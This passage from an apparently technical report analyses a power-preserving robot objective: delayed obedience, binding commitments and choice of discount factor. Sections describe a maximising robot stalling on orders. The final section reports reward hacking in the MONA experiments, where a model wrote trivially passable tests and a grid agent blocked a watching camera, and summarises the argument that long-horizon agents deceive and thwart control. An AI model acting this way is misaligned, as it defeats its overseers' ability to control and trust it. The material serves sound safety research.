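### Does the robot eventually obey?

Both papers say that the robot will obey. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham argue that it may delay but will eventually obey, because otherwise the person could not attain the goal. This gives the robot a good reason at moment 0 to want to be obedient later, but no reason to obey at moment 1. The models behind the claim, in which the robot asks for confirmation, don't test it either, because they start with the robot committing to act after a set number of confirmations.

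A variant without that commitment gives a strange result. Suppose that each turn the robot can either wait or carry out the person's current order, which it always does correctly. If it is going to act next turn, the person has nearly 1 bit of power while waiting and 0 bits afterwards. A fully maximising robot therefore prefers to wait one more turn, and the same argument applies on the next turn. But if it never acted, the person could attain neither goal, so acting would be better than waiting. With γ_h = 0.99 and ζ = 2, waiting and acting are equally good when the robot acts with a probability of about 2.4% per turn, so the person waits 41 turns on average. (The model and these figures are not from the papers.) The robot does eventually obey, but the delay has reduced the person's power while waiting to 0 bits, which cancels the benefit.

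This assumes that the robot follows the order when it acts. If it picks between A and B at random, the person has about −1 bit of power while waiting, which is worse than having either outcome. In that case, the robot acts at once and is right half the time.

### Binding commitments

Strotz's first strategy, restricting one's own future behaviour, solves the problem in the example. Before the person gives the order, the robot makes a binding promise to do as the person says. The state after the promise gives the person 1 bit, compared with −1 in the state without it. Since the robot scores next states, it has a reason to make the promise at any value of γ_r.

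Heitzig and Potham build the robot's promises into the world model. In each state, the robot can take only the actions it hasn't ruled out, and states with different histories of promises count as different states. A promise removes actions from later states, so the robot cannot break it. Their 2025 model of human behaviour also assumes that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They say this assumption is meant to give the robot an incentive to commit itself, not to be realistic.

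In the paper's two-button example, the robot has three options. It can do task A or task B straight away, which leaves the person with 0 bits of power. It can let the person press a button and then respond according to a plan it has not disclosed, in which case the person presses at random and, with ζ = 2, has −1 bit. Or it can first commit to doing A for one button and B for the other, which gives a person who never errs 1 bit. If people press the right button with probability p, committing first beats acting straight away when 2p² > 1, which means p must be above about 0.71. For people who make more mistakes than that, the robot prefers to choose the task itself.

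The promise lets the person know what the buttons do and binds the robot to respond accordingly. An explanation without a binding promise would only let the person know what the buttons do. As the order example shows, people can understand what an order means and still be unable to rely on it.

Heitzig and Potham generalise this in Proposition 9 of the 2026 paper. They assume that the robot fully maximises, so β_r is infinite, and that it can bindingly commit at the start to any pure policy, one that specifies a definite action in every state. They also assume that there is one perfectly rational person, who thinks any action the robot hasn't ruled out is possible, and whose goals don't concern the commitment itself. They conclude that the robot then does at least as well by committing to the pure policy that would maximise L without a commitment, and typically does better.

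Part of the proof is simple. If the robot promises to do what it would have done anyway, its behaviour stays the same, but the person can now plan around it and so attains every goal at least as reliably as before. The comparison with other possible promises is less convincing, because the proof treats the plan with the highest L as identical to "what r would do after not committing", and in the order example they differ.

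The button game even seems to contradict the proposition as worded. If the person thinks both buttons are equally likely to produce A and so presses at random, the robot's best plan without a promise is to ignore the buttons and always do A, which gives 0 bits. Promising to do that also gives 0 bits, while promising to follow the buttons gives 1 bit. The best plan to promise is the one that works best once people know about it, and it may work poorly if they don't. This strengthens the case for commitments, because the robot can gain more from them than the proposition implies.

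A promise may also raise the person's power in every state and still lower L, because it changes which states the person goes to. Suppose someone in a place with many options wants to reach a place with no way back, and has been trying an unreliable route. If the robot promises to keep a reliable route open, the person takes it. The promise gives them more power at the start but makes them more likely to end up with very little. The last step of the proof doesn't seem to account for this, although it can matter a great deal when γ_r is high.

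It also matters whether the robot fully maximises. If the final state in the order example continues forever at 0 bits, with γ_r = 0.99, the total penalty is 99.5 with the promise and 102.0 without it. These are close because the long stretch afterwards, which is the same in both cases, makes up most of both totals. At β_r = 5, the robot makes the promise with a probability of only about 53%, whereas with γ_r near 0 the same robot would make it more than 99.9% of the time. The far-sighted robot is much less reliable at making a promise that affects only one order, though the difference in penalty would add up if the person gave orders repeatedly.

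Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot could rarely explain a complicated policy in full. They suggest giving the robot a limited number of buttons, each committing it to one policy. To choose the policies, the robot would start with a few random goals, one per button, and find the best policy for each. It would then assign every other goal to the button whose policy serves it best, recompute the policies for the resulting groups, and repeat until little changes. They describe this approximation for a robot that gives most weight to immediate power.

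### When a policy changes its own rewards

The 2026 paper notes in its conclusion that a robot whose policy affects its own effective reward is an instance of performative reinforcement learning. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced this framework in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for systems that change their environment when deployed. For example, recommender systems change how their users behave, and self-driving cars change how pedestrians behave.

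In performative reinforcement learning, a performatively optimal policy achieves the highest value when the environment responds to it. A performatively stable policy is the best policy for the environment it produces, so a learner who takes that environment as given has no reason to change the policy.

The paper's example of the difference has a single state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of 1/2 − εθ and b gives 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. Choosing a a quarter of the time gives an average reward of 1/2 + ε/8 per step. But b's reward is then higher than a's, so a learner that treats the rewards as fixed switches entirely to b. This reduces θ to 0, which is stable but gives only 1/2 per step.

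Obedience is in a similar position. If A leaves the person with slightly more power than B, a maximising robot that takes people's power as given will do A whatever the order. Obeying may still be better from the start, since it gives the person a real choice, but it isn't stable. (When A and B are exactly equal, obeying is stable, but so is every other policy, and the soft choice rule settles on random picking.)

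Most methods in this field aim for stability. Mandal and colleagues prove that a learner that repeatedly re-optimises against the changed environment converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes a sufficiently large penalty term that keeps the policy from changing abruptly. The penalty their theorem requires grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million at γ = 0.99. This condition is sufficient for convergence, but a much smaller penalty may be enough in practice. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the assumptions needed for such convergence strong. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods all pursue stable policies that are suboptimal, and calls for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

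Heitzig and Potham's robot has an easier task in some respects. Its world model already specifies how its policy affects people's power, so it doesn't have to learn this through deployment. The model of human behaviour doesn't depend on the robot's undisclosed plans, so only the rewards change with the policy, while the transition probabilities stay fixed. In a finite world without cycles, the robot can find a solution directly by working backwards, without repeated retraining.

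But the robot will still follow that solution step by step, and finding the best plan from the start is harder. The robot can't simply work backwards, because to settle its behaviour at moment 1 it needs to know how much that behaviour matters at moment 0. Mandal and colleagues mention a related result for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. Computing the best commitment in these games is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A designer can avoid most of this difficulty by deciding in advance which promises matter, such as carrying out a confirmed order, and removing from the robot's options the actions that would break them.

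## Setting the discount factor

The designer sets γ_r as a single number below 1, and small differences close to 1 have large effects. For the same later gain, a robot with γ_r = 0.999 accepts a loss of human power that lasts about ten times as long as the loss a robot with γ_r = 0.99 would accept. Because γ_r discounts per step, its effect over real time also depends on how long the designer makes each step.

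### Total weight, half-life and horizon

The robot's weights on the present and all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ_r), which is 100 for γ_r = 0.99. The first N steps get a share of 1 − γ_r^N of this total, and all later steps get the remaining γ_r^N. The weight halves every ln 2 / (−ln γ_r) steps, which is its half-life.

| γ_r | Total weight | Half-life (steps) | Share on first 100 steps | Steps that hold 99% |
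|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 99.997% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 63% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 9.5% | 4,603 |

Researchers often call 1/(1 − γ) an agent's horizon. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, describe it as a rule of thumb for how far ahead rewards still have much influence. It also equals the weighted average delay to within one step. But at γ_r = 0.99, about 37% of the weight lies beyond step 100, so a robot with a "horizon" of 100 steps still gives substantial weight to step 150. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the ε-effective horizon, which is the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the weight. The last column of the table gives this horizon for ε = 1%.

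### The length of a step

With γ_r = 0.99, the half-life is 69 seconds if a step lasts a second and 69 years if it lasts a year. Heitzig and Potham used 0.99 in their 2025 simulation to make the robot far-sighted, which is reasonable in a small grid where the robot has to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside. If each step were a day, the same value would place only about 2.6% of the weight more than a year ahead. For a mean horizon of 50 years in daily steps, γ_r has to be about 0.999945.

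A discount factor is therefore clearer when stated with its half-life in real time. OpenAI did this for OpenAI Five, its 2018 system for the video game Dota 2. During training, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 (a half-life of 46 seconds) to 0.9997 (five minutes). At γ = 0.998, a 46-second half-life corresponds to about 7.5 steps per second.

To change the step length without changing how far ahead the robot looks, the designer raises γ_r to the power of the new length divided by the old one. A daily 0.99 becomes an hourly 0.99^(1/24), or about 0.99958. If the designer keeps 0.99 for hourly steps, the half-life falls from 69 days to less than three. Tallec and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed γ becomes more short-sighted as its steps get shorter.

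A quicker method calculates γ directly from the horizon. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) sets γ = 1 − Δt/T_h, where Δt is the step length and T_h is the horizon in physical time. With a horizon of 100 time units, γ is 0.99 for a step of 1 unit and 0.9 for a step of 10. Converting the 1-unit value exactly to a 10-unit step gives 0.99^10, or 0.904, which is close to 0.9. For a step of 50 units, the formula gives 0.5 but the exact conversion gives 0.605, so the formula suits only steps that are short compared with the horizon.

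The human discount factor γ_h needs the same conversion. With daily steps and γ_h = 0.99, a person's capability to attain a goal 30 days away is 0.99^30 = 0.74. With hourly steps and the same γ_h, it is 0.99^720, or less than 0.001. The robot would then treat people as almost unable to attain anything that takes a month.

Tallec and colleagues also multiply each reward by the length of its step. If all steps are equally long, this multiplies every total by the same number, so it doesn't change any choices. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly points out that the usual sum gives the first reward full weight regardless of the step's length. With a fixed step length, correcting this only rescales the total.

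Step length matters if a world model mixes long and short steps, as a robot that plans at several levels of detail might do. At a daily γ_r of 0.99, a week in a single step should count about 6.8 times as much as a day. If the designer counts both equally, the robot has a reason to pass bad periods in long steps, because they add fewer penalties.

Even a correct conversion doesn't keep the robot's behaviour the same. Tallec and colleagues prove that a single action's effect on the total shrinks towards zero as steps get shorter, which made standard learning methods break down in their experiments. Under soft maximisation, shorter steps also bring the robot's choices closer to chance. Suppose the robot can leave a person with 3 bits or 2 bits for one step, and the person has 3 bits at every later step either way. With β_r = 5, daily steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot makes the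 better choice 51.2% of the time. With correctly converted hourly steps, it does so 50.05% of the time. A designer who shortens the steps may therefore have to raise β_r as well.

### Three trades with one person

The effect of γ_r is easiest to see in complete trades. Take one person, with η = ξ = 1, who would otherwise have 3 bits of power forever. The penalty per step is then 2^(−I), which is 1/16 at 4 bits, 1/8 at 3 bits, 1/4 at 2 bits and 1 at 0 bits. The robot can change the person's power for T steps and then change it again permanently. Every course runs forever, so the robot can't gain by ending one early. (These trades and their figures follow from the formula and are not in the papers.)

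Let x = γ_r^T, the share of the total weight that falls after the first T steps. Every course has the same total weight, so comparing average penalties is enough. The baseline's average penalty is 1/8.

In an investment, the person has 2 bits for T steps and 4 bits forever after. The robot accepts it if

(1/4)(1 − x) + (1/16)x < 1/8

which simplifies to x > 2/3. The bridge in the river example has the same condition, because everyone there loses one bit during building and afterwards has one bit more than with the ferry.

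Spending down reverses the order, so the person has 4 bits for T steps and then 2 bits forever. The condition is (1/16)(1 − x) + (1/4)x < 1/8, which simplifies to x < 1/3. In a collapse, the person has 4 bits for T steps and then 0 bits forever. The condition is (1/16)(1 − x) + x < 1/8, which simplifies to x < 1/15.

Taking logarithms turns each condition into a bound on T. For the investment, T must be less than ln(3/2) / (−ln γ_r). For the other two, T must exceed ln 3 / (−ln γ_r) and ln 15 / (−ln γ_r), respectively.

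| Trade | Robot accepts if | γ_r = 0.9 | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment (2 bits, then 4) | γ_r^T > 2/3 | T up to 3 | T up to 40 | T up to 405 |
| Spending down (4 bits, then 2) | γ_r^T < 1/3 | T from 11 | T from 110 | T from 1,099 |
| Collapse (4 bits, then 0) | γ_r^T < 1/15 | T from 26 | T from 270 | T from 2,707 |

With daily steps and γ_r = 0.99, the robot would give someone one extra bit for nine months and then leave them with no choices forever. The same robot would turn down a two-month investment whose benefits never end.

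Raising γ_r postpones the point at which the robot accepts a collapse, but no value below 1 removes it. Making the disaster worse doesn't help much either, because each doubling of the permanent penalty, measured from the level during the good period, makes the robot reject the trade for only one more half-life. On this measure, a collapse is five times as bad as spending down, which postpones acceptance by only 160 steps at γ_r = 0.99. If everyone has the same power, the number of people multiplies every penalty equally, so the robot accepts the collapse from step 270 on whether it affects one person or a billion.

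### Discounting as a chance that the future won't happen

A designer can also derive γ_r from the risk that the process ends. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, start with an undiscounted process that ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, regardless of what has happened so far. The chance that it is still running at step k is γ^k, so the expected cost of that step is γ^k times its cost. Summing these expected costs gives the discounted sum. On this reading, γ_r = 0.99 means a 1% chance of ending at every step and an expected lifetime of about 100 steps.

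Reinhardt and colleagues use this to set γ for long-lasting engineering systems. If a process runs in hourly steps and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, then γ^175,200 = 0.7, so γ is about 0.999998. They call geometric discounting a "coarse model of a finite process lifetime", and it is very coarse for human lives. If people had a constant risk of death and a mean remaining lifetime of 50 years, about 13% of them would live another century.

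Heitzig and Potham suggest a separate discount factor for each person, which could reflect life expectancy, in their alternative formula, which adds up each person's power over time before combining people. With daily time steps, a remaining life expectancy of 50 years gives a factor of about 0.999945, and one of 10 years gives about 0.99973. Both people's power today would count equally, but the future of the person with 10 years left would have only a fifth of the total weight of the other person's. If the world model also predicted when people die, the formula would count the risk of death twice.

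The main sum needs an event that ends the future for everyone. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ may be inaccurate if termination depends on states or actions. But letting γ_r vary with the robot's actions would bring back the bias towards early endings. If the robot can make extinction more or less likely, the world model therefore has to include extinction as a persisting state with its own penalty.

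*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed γ and a separate survival probability that depends on the state and the action. It then replaces the survival requirements for individual future steps with one requirement on a discounted average. A process can meet this requirement even if it is certain to fail later. With γ = 0.99, a process that always survives the first 230 steps and always fails after that still meets a requirement of 90% survival. The robot accepts a late collapse for the same reason.

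Setting the discount factor is also harder if the designer doesn't know the risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that uncertainty about a constant risk produces hyperbolic weights, which fall more slowly later on. Suppose the designer expects a risk of 1% per step but thinks it could easily be 0.2% or 2.4%. If a gamma distribution with mean 0.01 (shape 2, rate 200) describes this uncertainty, the weight after t steps is 1/(1 + t/200)². By this report's calculation, the robot would then accept the collapse only if it began at about step 2,800 or later, compared with step 270 for a known risk of 1%.

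Low risks dominate the distant future because the process is unlikely to last that long if the risk is high. The axioms behind the human-power sum allow only geometric weights, so the designer can't use the hyperbolic curve directly. To reject the collapse for as long as the hyperbolic curve would, a single discount factor γ_r would have to be about 0.999, even though the average risk suggests 0.99.

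### When the robot may fail

Using the robot's own reliability as the survival probability gives the wrong result for human power, because people are still there after the robot breaks down. Suppose the robot can either do everything for a person, who then has 4 bits of power while it works and 0 once it fails, or teach the person to manage alone, which gives 3 bits throughout. If the designer puts the robot's failure only into γ_r, the robot always chooses to make the person dependent, because 4 bits is more than 3 at every moment before the failure and the world model contains no later moment in which the robot is gone.

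Heitzig and Potham suggest another method in both papers. The designer adds to the world model a probability δ per step that the robot becomes defunct, temporarily or permanently, and does nothing. People's power after the failure still counts. Heitzig and Potham say this should discourage policies that make people depend too much on the robot.

The example shows how strong the effect is. If failure is permanent, the share of the weight that lies after it is, on average,

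γ_r δ / (1 − γ_r + γ_r δ)

The robot accepts dependence only if this is less than 1/15, as in the collapse. At γ_r = 0.99, it refuses if δ exceeds about 0.07% per step, or one failure in about 1,390 steps.

Heitzig and Potham recommend a δ greater than 1 − γ_r, which is 1% when γ_r = 0.99, but don't explain this threshold. At the threshold, about half the weight lies after the failure. The robot would then refuse to make someone dependent for one extra bit if the failure would leave them with less than about 2.4 bits. With daily steps, the robot has to assume that it will last less than 100 days on average, which is deliberately pessimistic. With a horizon of 50 years, it only has to assume an average life of less than 50 years, and most machines' real failure rates would already satisfy that.

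Using both γ_r and δ is correct if they represent different things. γ_r might cover the chance of an event that ends everything, or a moral judgement about later power, while δ covers the robot's breakdown. If γ_r already includes the robot's failure rate, adding δ counts that risk twice. Suppose other reasons justify γ_r = 0.999 and the robot has a 1% chance of failing at each step. Multiplying the two survival probabilities gives a γ_r of about 0.989, and adding δ = 0.01 to the world model then counts the failure again. The half-life of human power falls from 693 steps to 63, and the discount factor alone limits the investment in the table to 36 steps instead of 405. The designer should keep δ and take the failure rate out of γ_r.

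Heitzig and Potham also propose a hedge against the robot becoming corrupted and starting to minimise human power. The world model includes a small chance at each step that this happens permanently. In the 2025 version, the designer reverses the sign of the reward in corrupted states, and reverses the sign of the value when passing it back to a healthy state. The two reversals cancel, so the healthy robot counts people's later losses correctly.

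The 2026 version applies the reversals to P and L, where they don't cancel because L also contains the constant log2(1 − γ_r), whose sign changes. Suppose a corrupted robot leaves one person at 0 bits forever. At γ_r = 0.99 the total penalty should be 100, but the reversed L gives 0.01. A healthy robot that gives the person 3 bits forever has a penalty of 12.5, so the hedge would make corruption look better than staying healthy.

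A safer version keeps all the penalties unchanged and changes only the prediction of how a corrupted robot behaves. Reversing the sign of the exponent in the robot's soft choice rule makes it favour the actions with the highest expected penalty. This also avoids a problem in the 2025 version, where the reversed values are positive and the papers' soft choice rule doesn't work for them.

### Choosing a value

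The designer should begin with the step length, then decide on the longest delay at which a permanent loss must still outweigh a stated present gain. Let a be the penalty per step if nothing changes, b the penalty during the gain and c the penalty after the loss. The robot is indifferent at a delay of T steps if

γ_r = ((a − b)/(c − b))^(1/T)

and any higher value makes it refuse the trade at that delay. (The procedure and its figures are not from the papers.)

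Suppose steps last a day, and the designer decides that a rise from 3 to 4 bits must not justify a later permanent fall to 0 bits, even if the fall is 100 years away. Then T = 36,525 and γ_r has to be above 15^(−1/36,525), or about 0.999926, which corresponds to a half-life of nearly 26 years. Rounding γ_r to 0.9999 would rule out the trade only for falls within about 74 years.

A softly maximising robot also needs a margin, because at the calculated value it is indifferent at 100 years and would choose the collapse half the time. For that probability to be at most 1% with β_r = 5, the collapse's total penalty must be about 2.5 times the baseline's, which requires a γ_r of about 0.999964.

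The designer then has to test the reverse trade, because a robot that protects the distant future also imposes larger sacrifices for it. The robot would accept the investment, with 2 bits now and 4 later, for up to 15 years without the margin and almost 31 years with it. In the longer case, many people would spend much of their adult lives with half their usual options.

If that is too long, adjusting γ_r alone won't help. Without the margin, the longest acceptable investment is always about 15% of the delay at which the robot starts to accept the collapse, because γ_r scales both by the same factor. The designer would have to accept a shorter period of protection, change η so that the penalty rises differently as power falls, or rule out long sacrifices directly.

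## Whether later human power should count for less

Heitzig and Potham require γ_r to be below 1 but give no moral reason for it. In 2025 they chose a discounted sum "for tractability", and in 2026 they made impatience an axiom. They explain the human discount factor γ_h by saying that a goal can become irrelevant while a person is still working towards it. That reason doesn't extend to γ_r, because someone whose old goal has lapsed still benefits from being able to attain new ones. Economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether later welfare should count for less, and only some of their reasons apply to power.

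### The case against discounting

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, and blamed the practice on weak imagination.

Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit set out the argument more fully in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). Nobody thinks a harm matters less for every mile that separates it from us, and they see no better reason to reduce its weight for every year. They accept that later effects are often less certain or fall on richer people. But uncertainty and wealth don't change at a constant rate over time, so a planner should count them directly.

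The argument applies to power without much change, since being unable to choose is no better for a person in 2126 than in 2026. Discounting can also give extreme results. With daily steps, γ_r = 0.99 and η = ξ = 1, one person at 0 bits today counts for as much as a billion people at 0 bits for a day less than six years from now. (This figure and the others below that use the human-power formula are calculated here, not taken from the papers.)

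Heitzig and Potham suggest that their soft choice rule discourages disempowerment in the far future even with discounting. Delaying every action's consequences equally scales all the scores by the same factor, so the robot's relative probabilities stay the same. But this is true only if the time before the consequences arrive adds no penalty. Suppose one action lets a person keep 3 bits of power forever, while another permanently reduces them to 0 bits. With γ_r = 0.99 and β_r = 5, the robot favours the first action by about 33,000 to 1 if the loss is immediate, by 27 to 1 if it comes after 200 steps, and by only 1.25 to 1 after 500.

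The usual objection to giving all times equal weight is that it demands too much of people alive now. Ramsey admitted that his rule called for far more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Cowen and Parfit reply that if a sacrifice is excessive, the planner should limit it rather than pretend that its later benefits are small.

### Reasons economists give for discounting

The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, largely accepted the case against discounting. It discounted later welfare by only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would no longer exist. This reason also applies to power, as the survival reading of γ_r does, provided the robot can't affect the risk.

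In *A Question of Balance* (2008), William Nordhaus discounted future welfare at 1.5% a year. He chose his parameters so that his model matched observed market returns. His reason was that a climate project should compete with other investments, because choosing it wastes resources if investing in ordinary capital would leave later generations better off.

The robot doesn't need a discount factor to compare building a school with building a bridge, because its world model already predicts how much later power each would give people. Market returns also reflect how impatient people are about their own consumption. That impatience may be a reasonable guide to how they would trade their own power over a few years, but over a century the robot is mostly trading one person's power against another's, and people's saving decisions don't show how much other people's power should count.

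The table applies both rates to two trades from the previous section, the investment (2 bits, then 4) and the collapse (4 bits, then 0).

| Discounting | Half-life | Accepts the investment for up to | Accepts a collapse after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year (Stern) | 693 years | 406 years | 2,709 years |
| 1.5% a year (Nordhaus) | 47 years | 27 years | 182 years |

Stern's rate protects people for millennia, but it would also let the robot halve everybody's options for four centuries.

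### Growing wealth and growing power

Economists also discount later consumption because later people will probably be richer and get less benefit from an extra pound. In the standard formula, the discount rate on consumption is the discount rate on welfare plus the growth rate multiplied by a number for how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Nordhaus set this number to 2 and Stern to 1. With growth of 2% a year, Nordhaus's discount rate on consumption is 5.5% and Stern's is 2.1%.

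In the human-power formula, η already makes an extra bit matter less to people who have many. If P grows by 0.02 bits a year and η = 1, the value of an extra bit falls by about 1.4% a year before any discounting. Lowering γ_r because people will have more power would count the same growth twice.

The two parameters correspond closely. Suppose ξ = 1 and there is one person, whose options grow in proportion to their wealth w, so that I = log2 w. The penalty is then w^(−η), and the economists' parameter is 1 + η. With η = 1 it is 2, the same as Nordhaus's.

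But human power may not grow. If P falls by 0.02 bits a year, an extra bit becomes about 1.4% more valuable each year, which almost cancels Nordhaus's 1.5%. If γ_r included a hidden assumption of growth, the robot would give later power too little weight when human power is falling, the case that Heitzig and Potham most want to prevent.

### The problem of infinitely many generations

Treating all months equally is difficult if the future never ends. Suppose human power alternates forever between high and low months, and the robot can turn one low month into a high one. The new course is clearly better, but it still has infinitely many months of each kind, so it is a reordering of the original. A rule that ignores order must rank the two courses as equal.

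Peter Diamond, in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), considered a weaker requirement, only that reordering finitely many moments must not change the ranking. He showed that no complete ranking can meet it while always favouring improvements and responding continuously to small changes. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and proved that no rule that assigns a number to every infinite stream can meet the other two conditions. A value function is such a rule, so it must either let some finite reordering change the ranking or fail to favour some improvement.

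Ramsey avoided infinite totals by measuring how far each moment fell short of the best attainable state, which he called Bliss. If a nation approaches Bliss fast enough, the total shortfall is finite. Heitzig and Potham's penalty also measures a shortfall, but from infinite power. If P starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 bits at every step forever, the undiscounted penalties add up to about 145 (with η = 1). If P stays constant, the total is infinite, so the robot can't compare 1 bit forever with 3 bits forever.

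The impossibility results are a strong argument for discounting in an endless world, but they don't determine how much to discount. They also don't apply to the 2026 framework as it stands, because all its trajectories end. With γ_r = 1, the sum in a finite world satisfies all the axioms about time except impatience.

### What the alternatives cost

A designer could set γ_r = 1 and stop the sum at a fixed date, so that the robot weighs all times before the date equally and ignores everything after it. With a date 100 years away, it would accept the investment for up to 33 years and a collapse in the last 6.7 years. The robot becomes more short-sighted as the date approaches, and 15 years before the end it would accept a collapse due in just over 14 years. Postponing the date every year avoids this but makes the robot time-inconsistent.

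The choice of date can also be arbitrary. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a paper on planning energy systems, compares an option whose cost rises steadily with one whose cost fluctuates around the same trend. Without discounting, which option is cheaper keeps changing as the end year moves. At a discount rate of 3%, it stops changing once the horizon reaches about 17 years.

The system could instead minimise the long-run average penalty, which needs neither a discount factor nor an end date. However, no finite period affects such an average. A century in which everybody has 0 bits, followed by 3 bits forever, scores the same as 3 bits from the start. This seems to rule out the average for a system meant to protect people alive now.

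Letting γ_r approach 1 without reaching it looks more promising. In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proved that in any finite decision problem some policy is best for every discount factor close enough to 1. (His proof assumes fixed rewards, whereas human power depends on the robot's policy.) Such a policy avoids the lost century if it can do so without permanently reducing human power. But it would accept a thousand years at 0 bits for a permanent gain of a thousandth of a bit.

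Soft maximisation weakens even this protection, for the same reason that it made the far-sighted robot unreliable about promises. Suppose the robot can leave a person with 3 bits throughout, or with 0 bits for the first 100 steps and 3 bits afterwards. At γ_r = 0.99 and β_r = 5, the odds that it chooses the first option are about 4,750 to 1. At γ_r = 0.9999, it chooses the second about 42% of the time. A designer who makes the robot more far-sighted therefore has to raise β_r too, to keep the robot from often choosing options that reduce people's power in the near term.

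Hyperbolic weights make the robot time-inconsistent if it always measures delays from the present. With the curve from the previous section, 1/(1 + t/200)², it would accept a collapse 3,000 steps away, then want to cancel it a little over 200 steps after accepting it.

That problem can be solved if the curve comes from uncertainty about a constant risk that the future ends. Every step that humanity survives is evidence that the risk is low, so γ_r should rise, from about 0.990 at the start to 0.9993 after 2,800 steps. The designer can put a clock in the world model and tie γ_r to the date. All the weights then come from one curve fixed at the start, and the robot has no reason to reverse its plans. However, the formula then changes with the date, while the axioms require it to stay the same.

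### Errors in the world model

One practical reason for a short horizon is that the robot has to predict later power with a world model that may be wrong. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the discount factor used to judge a policy from the one used to find it. They generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, and estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. They planned in these models with different discount factors and judged the resulting policies in the true problem with a factor of 0.99. When data were scarce, planning with a lower factor often gave better results, and the best planning factor rose as the data increased.

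Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If rewards are fixed and the planning factor is 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward can be optimal (barring ties), whatever the model predicts. With a factor close enough to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities. The planner is then more likely to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model.

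They also prove an upper limit on the loss, but it is little help in choosing a value. For a problem of this size, with a planning factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, the part of the limit due to model error falls below the largest possible loss only with about 270,000 samples for each state and action. The experiments are better evidence, though a problem with ten random states is much simpler than a society.

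This shows that a planner with a poor model may serve the distant future better by planning less far ahead, not that later power matters less. A designer should therefore choose γ_r on moral grounds and, if necessary, plan with a lower discount factor. *POMRL* (2022), a follow-up, finds that better prior knowledge of the transitions favours a larger planning discount factor, so the designer should raise it as the model improves.

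When the reward is human power, a lower planning factor also gives less protection against model errors than Jiang and colleagues' first result suggests. That result assumes that the planner knows the rewards, but the robot calculates people's power from the same world model it plans with. Even with γ_r near 0, the robot relies on predictions about goals that people will take many steps to reach.

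Model errors also differ between situations. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the planning horizon for each state according to how much error accumulates around it, and reports more efficient learning than its comparison methods. Lowering γ_r itself wherever the model is poor would be a bad way to imitate this, because it would give the robot a reason to steer people into the regions it models worst, even if they have less power there. With γ_r = 0.99, 3 bits of power forever gives a total penalty of 12.5, while 1 bit forever in a poorly modelled region with γ_r = 0.9 gives only 5.

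A short horizon can also stop a system from gathering useful information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an ordinary planner with an agent whose objective includes a value for information. On two tasks that required several observations, the agents behaved identically at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was higher by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. On a third task, with a single way of observing, the discount factor made almost no difference. A robot that weighs human power may similarly need a long horizon to find it worthwhile to ask people questions or test its model before acting.

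### Proposals for short-horizon systems

Some researchers want advanced AI systems to avoid long-term planning even if their models are good. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. They expect that testing won't reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. They therefore propose that governments bar developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

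A capable human-power robot with a discount half-life of decades seems to fall under this proposal. The robot's defenders could answer that its objective, unlike most, rewards leaving people in control. But that answer depends on the power measure and the world model being right, and if Cohen and colleagues are correct about testing, a developer would struggle to confirm this before deployment.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a short-sighted agent that still does useful long-term work. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to get a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. The agent optimises only the reward for its next action, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. That reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can learn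 long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In a grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. When it planned far enough ahead, it blocked the camera watching the hole and scored with a second block as well. With a shorter horizon, it did the task as intended, but when the approval signal was noisy, it needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed at all.

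The two language-model experiments had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about plans that take decades. Farquhar and colleagues also expect the method to reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They don't recommend it for current systems, and it doesn't prevent single-step hacks.

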